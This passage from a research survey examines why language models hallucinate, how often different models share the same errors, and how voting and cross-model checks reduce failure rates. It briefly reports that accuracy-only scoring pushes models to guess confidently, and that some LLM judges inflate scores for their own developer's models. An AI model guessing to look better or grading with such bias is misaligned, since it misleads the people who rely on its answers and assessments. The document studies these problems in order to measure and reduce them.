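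Their proof compares writing statements with classifying them. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are false. In the classification task, half the examples are valid statements from the training text and half are false statements picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we label a statement valid when the model's probability of generating it is above $1/|E|$, and false otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of examples that this "is it valid?" classifier gets wrong. The share of the model's own output that is false then satisfies

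$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from the two ways of misclassifying a statement. If the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, and therefore 5% of the test. If the model matches the text, 10% of its output also consists of statements with probability at most $1/|E|$. The valid ones can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, and the rest of that 10% is false.

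The term $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold. When $\delta$ is small, the model is calibrated in a weak sense. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because, if it were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would make the model fit the text better.

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and rarely errs. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a classifier can do no better than chance on a person whose birthday never appears in the training text. The next step is to estimate how often such people come up.

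The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Remove one birthday statement at random from the training text. The probability that it was the only one about that person is the share of statements that are singletons, meaning that they concern someone whose birthday appears exactly once. A fresh statement from the same source will concern someone new with about the same probability. If $sr$ is this singleton rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, then with at least 99% probability

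$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements and 20 million of them are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A calibrated model will give a false birthday at least 18% of the time if people come up as often as they do in the text. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be about 90 points and the bound would be useless.

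In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can do almost as well as the bound allows, with a failure rate of at most 20.1% in this example. The model in their proof remembers every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, so it makes errors only about people it has never seen. For those people, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. The singletons thus indicate how much is missing from the text, although a real model may also forget facts that it saw only once.

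In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on simple word-prediction models, each trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the theory, but the strength of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they use the bound only as a qualitative guide. A low singleton rate also does not guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that models have often invented book and article references, even though real references usually appear in many places.

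### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that replied "I don't know" about every unseen person would never give a false birthday. It would still satisfy the inequality, because its $\delta$ would be large, at least 18 percentage points in the example. OpenAI's 2025 preprint therefore describes hallucinations as "inevitable only for base models". It gives the example of a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can move a real model in that direction by rewarding abstention in later training.

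Giving up calibration is not enough to eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The second assumption doesn't hold for facts that a system can look up or work out, such as the value of $3 + 8$.

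To abstain when it should, a model must also recognise what it knows, which takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact and only has to tell those facts from a vastly larger number of false claims. Recognising every fact while accepting at most 1% of the false claims takes about 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and lowering that limit to 0.1% raises the requirement to about 10 bits. If the model is allowed to miss a fifth of the facts, it needs only about 4.6 bits per fact at the 1% limit, so it can save memory by answering fewer questions.

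When memory is limited and training uses the standard measure of error for probability estimates, the best strategy is to assign the same high confidence to all the facts and some falsehoods. A stricter confidence threshold therefore can't separate those falsehoods from the facts. Guo and Li argue that memory is limited even in models with billions of parameters, because isolated facts have to share space with grammar and reasoning. Retrieval eases the shortage because the model no longer has to store the facts itself.

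### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing is always the better strategy, so developers who select models by accuracy will tend to select ones that guess. Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

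They demonstrated the problem by testing four leading models of early 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. All four models made fewer errors but would have dropped in a ranking by accuracy.

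The incentive to guess also affects systems with search, since a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing. But this incentive results from how people grade models, and they can change the grading, for example by stating in the question that wrong answers lose points.

### Systems with lookups, checkers and abstention

The insurer's questions concern its own policies, which retrieval can supply with each question. How often those policies appeared in the training text then matters much less, but the model can still misread them. When OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the question. A reasoning model from the same developer spelled the word out and counted correctly, so the error was a weakness of one model and not a general limit.

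A checker might catch such a misreading. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a checker trained only on true statements typically cannot detect hallucinations, but that detection becomes possible in a very broad class of cases when the training also includes false statements labelled as false. The proof does not establish how many labelled examples the checker needs, or what happens if some labels are wrong.

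None of these theorems gives a numerical floor for an application like the insurer's. The singleton bound comes closest, but it describes a base model. To use it, the insurer would have to know how often each relevant fact appeared in the training text and how far later training had moved the model away from calibration. For a system that can decline every question, the floor is zero. The number of questions it can answer at a failure rate of, say, 1% depends on what its users ask, which errors its checkers miss and which errors its models share. The insurer can find that number only by measuring it.

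## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

The shared-error floor depends on how often models are wrong together and how often their wrong answers match. Researchers have measured this mostly on multiple-choice tests, where matching answers are easy to spot. They consistently find that models share errors much more often than they would if their errors were independent. The cause is less clear, and part of the effect comes from faults in the tests.

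### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers from two leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford University's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

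When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. In the most unusual case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Using the second model to check the first would have caught almost no errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

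When both models were wrong, those from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared base architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more often, especially on HELM. There, two models of average accuracy from different developers agreed on 60% of their joint errors, and the regression implies about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. The equivalent increase on Hugging Face was about 5 points. Buying the best model from each of several developers therefore gives less protection than a buyer might expect from the different brands.

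These figures suggest that the earlier estimate of the floor was too low. That estimate was 0.24% for three models with 90% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.3, and it assumed that a model that errs picks the tempting wrong answer half the time ($s = 0.5$). If one tempting answer accounted for all the matches on HELM, $s^2$ would be 0.6 and $s$ about 0.77, which would raise the floor to about 0.9%.

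Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They rated 450 of the pairings by hand, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated these differences between models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared error, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

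### When a model supplies the answer key

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge and graded other models against its answers. A weaker model then gets credit whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge, while a stronger model loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 70, including 65 of the judge's 80 and 5 of the other 20. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and if they agree on 60% of those, they share 9 wrong answers. The judge accepts answers that match its own, so it scores the weaker model at 65 + 9 = 74, four points too high. It has accepted 9 of the model's 30 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 30%. Suppose a stronger model is right on 90 questions, including 78 of the judge's 80 and 12 of the other 20.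 Both are wrong on 8 and, at the same rate of agreement, share about 5 wrong answers, so the stronger model scores about 83, seven points too low.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern with every judge they tried, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own developer. They recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model, using questions with known answers.

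### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option legal questions without access to search. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on HELM because the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. If 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models would agree about 76% of the time.

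A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. Shared errors made a large difference, because 15 independent voters with 75% accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. But the vote lost to Gemini partly because weak models, two of them below 60%, had as many votes as the strongest. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore only partly right.

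At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. But if 15 models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of that knowledge.

### Choosing models that fail on different questions

If voting suffers from shared errors, a developer can look for models that make different ones. Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and then repeatedly add the one that contributes the most new information about the correct answer. In symbols, they add the model $j$ with the largest

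$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ is the new model's answer and $X_S$ are the answers of the models already chosen. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty about $Y$. A model that always repeats another's answers adds nothing, however accurate it is.

They tested this with 12 models on 8,366 yes-or-no questions made from a medical exam, using 80% of the questions to choose and combine models and the rest to test the result. The models' hidden error scores correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 within the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. The five most accurate models were mostly from OpenAI and had a failure rate of 17.0% per question. The method instead chose two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, which had a failure rate of 16.3%. GPT-5-chat alone failed on about 16.9% of questions in one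 of the runs, so running five models instead of one gained little. A method that looked only for accurate models that repeat each other as little as possible did worse. Its second and third picks were about 66% accurate, and its failure rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the failure rate was lowest with six models, at 14.1%. With all 13 it was 17.1%, worse than GPT-4.1 alone. Shared errors explain why adding models stops helping, but the failure rate then rises because of how Turkmen and colleagues' system combines the votes. It learns which answer to give for each pattern of votes, and 13 yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns. With only 8,000 questions to learn from, many patterns appeared rarely or never. The best number of models therefore depends on how much graded data the developer has and how the system combines the votes.

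This method needs graded answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, choose models without them. They measure how well two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts compress together as computer files, correcting for length and the mix of characters. Replies with similar word sequences compress well. Among 38 models, pairs with less similar replies tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the association was modest. Under majority voting, the most diverse panels of five gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels. When at least four of the five had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered.

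Choosing models from different families can achieve even less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether fixed claims were true. They read most verdicts from the models' internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 in pairs from different families and 0.36 in pairs from the same family. But both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs, close to the 9.8% in same-family pairs, and with another kind of probe the cross-family figure was slightly higher. Two models can also be wrong together by coincidence, which happens often when both have high error rates. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to test specific pairs than to rely on family.

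Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts. It misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

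### An earlier experiment with software

Engineers once hoped for similar protection from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer votes on the results. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. On average, a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

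Voting still helped considerably. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen versions would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, while a single version would fail on about 700. If failures had been independent, at least two of the three would have failed together on about one input in a million.

Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and others objected that the students had not followed the strict development process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, not whether the method was useful. That seems a fair defence, although one experiment with students can't show how strongly professional teams' failures would correlate. When Knight and Leveson analysed the faults, they found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different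 mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee proved in 1985 that teams working separately will fail together if some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that if the teams use methods with different weaknesses, joint failures can be even rarer than they would be if failures were independent. Language models have so far come nowhere near that, but this result is the reason to look for models with different weaknesses and not just different developers.

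### Possible causes

The usual explanation for these shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, attribute the correlations to overlapping internet data, and Tieman and Markou also suspect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Neither paper tests these explanations. Kim and colleagues found that models with a shared architecture agree more, which is consistent with common origins but doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of other similarities. A direct test would need models that differ only in their training text.

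In a small exploratory sample, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models chose the same wrong options on science questions more often than chance would predict. Ding suggests that, besides shared training data, common misconceptions and flawed questions may explain this.

Flawed questions may contribute more to shared mistakes than they seem to. All the models missed the same five Colombian questions. Manrique and colleagues describe one of these as ambiguous and another as a matter of contested doctrine, and a third required a document the models had not been given. Another of the ten hardest questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", despite several rounds of expert review.

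A wrong answer key can also make good models look more correlated than weak ones. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 2% of questions, and two models make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models know 60% of the answers, they will give the same answer on about 35% of the questions where the key marks both wrong, close to the chance rate of 33%. If both know 90%, they will agree on about 68%, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones that both got right. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found. The insurer should therefore inspect shared errors by hand before it uses them to estimate a floor, because a misconception that every model shares harms customers, while an error in the key does not.

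Models can also agree on multiple-choice tests because they prefer certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that this preference was the largest shared pattern among 24 models, apart from differences in overall skill. The pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it is unlikely to explain much of the agreement among leading models.

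Faulty answer keys and models' preferences for certain answer letters matter less in forecasting, where later events determine the correct answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison is loose because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

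### Yes-or-no and free-text answers

How often voting among models misses an error depends on the form of the answer, and yes-or-no questions are the worst case. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them. Voting among these models therefore can't bring the error rate on these questions below 5.7%.

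Models may all get the same question wrong more often when they answer in free text, because they can't guess the right option by luck. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a pool was wrong on the same question. The pool had up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPQA Diamond, the science test in the table, normally has four options per question. Chen also asked 79 of its questions without the options and had five LLM judges grade the replies.

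| Test | Answer format | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple choice | 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Free text | 79 | 12.7% | 6–22% |
| MATH-500 | Free answer | 330 | 5.2% | 3–8% |
| Competitive programming | Code | 63 | 7.9% | 3–18% |

When the same 79 questions were multiple-choice, each was answered correctly by at least one model. The format clearly matters, although removing the options may have made some questions ambiguous, and the judges may have rejected some correct replies. The mathematics figure also looks too high. The best model in the pool scored only 84% on MATH-500, whereas DeepSeek had reported 97% for its R1 model in January 2025. Chen's automatic grading may therefore have marked some correct answers wrong for every model, which would have the same effect as a faulty answer key.

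Multiple-choice tests can thus understate how often all the models are wrong. They can also overstate how often a vote hides the error, because models that all miss a free-text question may give different wrong answers. Chen's figures record only whether answers were right or wrong, so they do not show how often the wrong answers matched. The insurer would have to compare the wrong answers, counting two differently worded replies as a match if they make the same false claim.

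Correlations between pairs of models also underestimated how often a large panel fails together. A hidden-factor model like the one Turkmen and colleagues use predicted that all 67 models would be wrong on 2.1% of the mathematics questions, but the measured rate was 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for pairs and became steadily worse as Chen added models.

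## Experiments with voting and multi-model ensembles

Shared errors do little harm when a task divides into small steps that a model nearly always gets right. In 2025, researchers used voting to complete such a task, with more than a million steps, without a mistake. Voting helps less on ordinary questions. A vote among models is usually more accurate than the average member and sometimes more accurate than the best one, and the failure rate falls most when the system is allowed to withhold answers.

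### A million steps without an error

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that errs on 1% of moves makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, and one mistake makes the solution wrong. In earlier tests, reasoning models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

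*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the task by calling the model separately for every move. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model therefore never reads a long record of earlier moves, which would make errors more likely.

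MAKER then votes on each move. It samples replies until one of them is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right reply has probability $p$ and all the wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case, the right reply wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The same rule applies to the margin of an ordinary vote, but MAKER fixes the margin and lets the number of votes vary, so it takes extra votes only on moves where the replies disagree.

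The system also discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), and generates another. Short replies were wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens, in which the model had often started to argue in circles.

Suppose the model gets 99.9% of moves right. With one reply per move, it has practically no chance of solving the puzzle without an error. With $k=2$, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, and the chance of a perfect solution is 35%. With $k=3$, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and the chance is 99.9%. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need only $k=4$ for the same chance.

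Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, and set $k$ to 3. The great majority of moves needed only three votes, so the run took just over three million calls. They estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the steps and the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each move had exactly one right reply, and a program could check whether two replies were identical. The right reply was also more likely than any other at every step, which is hard to guarantee in other tasks. If the right reply had a probability of 40% at one step and a single wrong reply had the other 60%, a vote with $k=3$ would choose correctly at that step only 23% of the time, and a larger $k$ would lower that rate further.

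Step 10,241 came close to this, taking 18 votes because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. The wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print propose the same illegal move but give different resulting positions. Only replies that matched in full counted as votes for the same answer, so the wrong votes were split. The first two replies to a step were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and discarding long or malformed replies removed some of these cases.

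Much of the insurer's work lacks these conditions. A letter to a customer has many acceptable wordings, so two good drafts almost never match. An unusual claim does not come with a list of steps that leads to the right decision. And if a model has absorbed a common misconception, its most likely answer is wrong, and voting will select that answer. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and that carrying out a plan is different from devising one. In a preliminary experiment, they let the model itself divide multiplication problems into steps. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

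### Demanding a larger majority

*Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) works out which errors a vote can remove. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, giving the right answer 56 times, one wrong answer 24 times, and various other wrong answers 20 times. The question's "bewilderment" is the share of those various other answers, 20%. Its "deceptiveness" is the share of the remaining 80 answers that are the common wrong one, 30%. With enough samples, the most common answer is almost certain to be right if deceptiveness is below one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is above. Bewilderment only affects how many samples this takes.

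A stricter threshold turns some of the remaining errors into abstentions. A system that required 60% of the votes would withhold its answer to the question above, where the correct answer won by 56 votes to 24. It would also abstain if the wrong answer had won by the same margin. But it would still deliver a wrong answer that came up 95 times out of 100.

In the first experiments, 50 copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B answered arithmetic problems without showing their work. As the voting threshold rose, the failure rate per delivered answer fell from 39% to 12% on multiplication and from 52% to 35% on longer expressions. The vote increased the number of right answers only when the models could write out their reasoning.

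A smaller version, Llama 3 8B, then extracted three facts from 500 heart ultrasound reports written at two Philadelphia hospitals: the ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), the severity of any mitral valve narrowing, and the severity of any mitral valve leakage.

| Fact extracted | Failure rate, single answer | Failure rate, ordinary vote | Failure rate per delivered answer, strict threshold |
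|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Valve narrowing | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| Valve leakage | 30% | 26% | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from withholding answers. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues call the loss of yield relatively modest and suggest the method for work where not every question needs an automatic answer. A hospital that wanted every report processed would need staff to read the ones left unanswered. A failure rate of 7% is also still high for a fact that could affect an operation.

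### Several models or more samples of one

Raising the threshold cannot expose an error that one model makes consistently, but comparing its answers with another model's might. Liu tested this by having Qwen3-235B write 12 candidate answers to each question and comparing three ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency took the most common answer. In self-scoring, Qwen rated each of its candidates from 0 to 10. For cross-model agreement, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered the question once without seeing the candidates, and the system chose the candidate that matched the largest number of their answers.

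The table gives the percentage of right answers on seven tests. The first five are mathematics tests, ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME). GPQA covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The "best possible" column counts a question as right if at least one of the 12 candidates was right. The last column gives the measured shared-error floor for the four models.

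| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Cross-model agreement | Best possible | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 0 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 4.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 1.4 |
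| GPQA | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 | 14.3 |

Cross-model agreement came first on every test. Its 20-point lead on AIME-2024 is the most striking result, but it amounts to 17 problems solved against 11. Liu can show that this lead is unlikely to be chance because both methods were tested on the same problems, though its size is very uncertain. The seven-point lead on OlympiadBench is better evidence because it rests on 674 problems. On GPQA the lead was five questions, which could easily be chance. Self-scoring, in which a model grades its own work, never did noticeably better than a simple vote, so the calls it used were wasted here.

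Liu attributes the advantage to the models' different errors. Repeated samples from one model had an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Even with 32 samples from Qwen, self-consistency reached only 43.3% on AIME-2024, while the four models, answering once each and voting directly, reached 70.0%.

The choice of models accounts for some of that gap. Removing Claude or Kimi from the panel lowered its score on AIME-2024 to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. Liu also compared mixed panels with repeated samples from each of the four models in turn, so that the average strength was equal. In that comparison, mixing models gained 12 to 17 points on AIME-2024, but on AIME-2025 and GPQA the effect ranged from a one-point loss to a four-point gain. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat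 the strongest member when the members are very unequal.

The panel was more useful for deciding when to abstain. On MATH-500, the four models' vote had a failure rate of 4.4% per question. When the system delivered only unanimous answers, the failure rate fell to 0.5% at a yield of 85%. However, 30% of the unanimous answers were wrong on MMLU-Pro, at a yield of 48%, and 23% were wrong on GPQA, at a yield of 13%. The agreement threshold cannot be raised above unanimity to remove those errors.

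These floors are imprecise. The models had no shared errors on 60 AIME problems, but that result is compatible with a true floor of almost 5%. The grader marked all the models wrong on six of the 198 GPQA questions, but Liu found that their answers to two of these were right and in a format that the grader rejected. On a third, the models gave an energy per mole and the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which leaves three clear errors.

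Liu also tried asking two of the four models first and calling the other two only if the first pair disagreed. This was as accurate as the full panel on all five tests where it was tried, and it took an average of 2.2 calls per question on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME-2024, instead of four.

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) set a harder standard in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* by comparing each team of models with its best member. They formed teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 tasks, including school mathematics, graduate science, anatomy and common misconceptions. Each team split 40 samples per question equally among its members, and each single model also had 40, so the teams had no advantage in the number of calls.

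Across 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, the team's vote was on average 9.7% more accurate than its worst member, 3.7% more accurate than its median member and 1.3% more accurate than its best member. These gains are relative, so if the best member were 80% accurate, the team would be about 81% accurate. The vote beat the best member in 92% of the teams, but all 586 teams drew on the same 15 models and answered the same questions, so their results largely repeat one another.

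Till and colleagues also used the teams to detect errors. They grouped replies with the same meaning and calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the replies are spread:

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of replies that give answer $i$. If one model gives the same wrong answer 40 times, the entropy is zero and the answer looks certain. If half the samples come from a second model that consistently gives another answer, the entropy rises to about 0.69 and the system can abstain. Weak members make this signal worse by disagreeing with correct answers. When the researchers chose teams whose members were similar in strength, whether strong or weak, only 68% of the teams detected errors better than their best member. Several models that share a misconception can also outvote one expert model.

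Stronger models gained more from being combined with other models. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model tends to repeat the same mistake, which leaves more for other models to catch. This can be consistent with the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models more often choose the same wrong answers, if a strong model repeats its own mistakes even more often than it shares other models' mistakes.

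### Comparing answers claim by claim

Long answers pose a different problem, since two of them can agree on nine facts and differ on a tenth. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon that splits an answer into sentences. It rewords the original question in several ways and typically collects ten more answers from different models. A judge model then compares each sentence with each of these answers, scoring the pair 0 if the other answer supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. When the weighted average for a sentence is too high, another model rewrites that sentence using the evidence against it.

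In one example, a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport stated that his doctorate came from the University of California, Berkeley. FINCH-ZK changed this to Brandeis University and left the other ten sentences alone. But a final step then rewrote the whole biography with material from the other answers, and any new facts could introduce new errors.

On GPQA, FINCH-ZK raised the accuracy of Claude 4 Sonnet from 71.7% to 75.8% and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 68.2% to 76.8%. The test had 198 questions, so these gains amount to 8 and 17 more correct answers. Plain voting among different models raised Llama's score to 73.7% but slightly lowered Claude's, to 71.2%. When Claude wrote all the comparison answers, FINCH-ZK did not improve accuracy, which supports using other models for the comparison.

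These scores are about twice as high as Liu's on the same 198 questions. Liu's examples of GPQA errors are free-text answers, so the models in that study may not have seen the answer options. The differences between methods within each study are more informative than the absolute scores.

Goel and colleagues report much larger gains when an LLM judge with access to reference explanations graded the accuracy of whole responses. Llama's score rose from 42.9% to 90.9%, but only 76.8% of its responses chose the right option, so the judge must have approved at least 14% of responses with a wrong final answer. Claude's score also jumped to about 90% when Llama did the rewriting, although Claude chose the right option slightly less often than when it did its own rewriting. The judge seems to have rewarded something about Llama's rewriting other than correctness.

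In a set of 847 responses that people had checked, FINCH-ZK detected 53% of the faulty ones, a false acceptance rate of 47%. Using Llama 4 Scout as the judge model instead raised the share detected to about 80%, but also caused more false alarms. The choice of judge affected detection more than the number of comparison answers, which had no consistent effect.

The full procedure cost about 39 cents per question, 40 times as much as a single answer from Claude, and took 3.4 times as long. With three comparison answers, the cost fell to 16 times that of a single answer, but accuracy on GPQA was 69.7%, lower than for the original answers. Goel and colleagues also asked three people to compare original and revised answers to 50 questions. They preferred the revised answers in 42 cases, but these were 50% longer, and readers may have liked the extra detail.

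*Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (Fang, Mola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta for legal and privacy work. The system asks four models for four drafts each and delivers the draft most similar to all the others, without rewriting it. To measure similarity, it compares both meaning and word sequences. If even the best draft is not similar enough, the system abstains. In Meta's own use, 81% of its suggestions compared favourably with reference answers written by people, which measures preference, not a failure rate.

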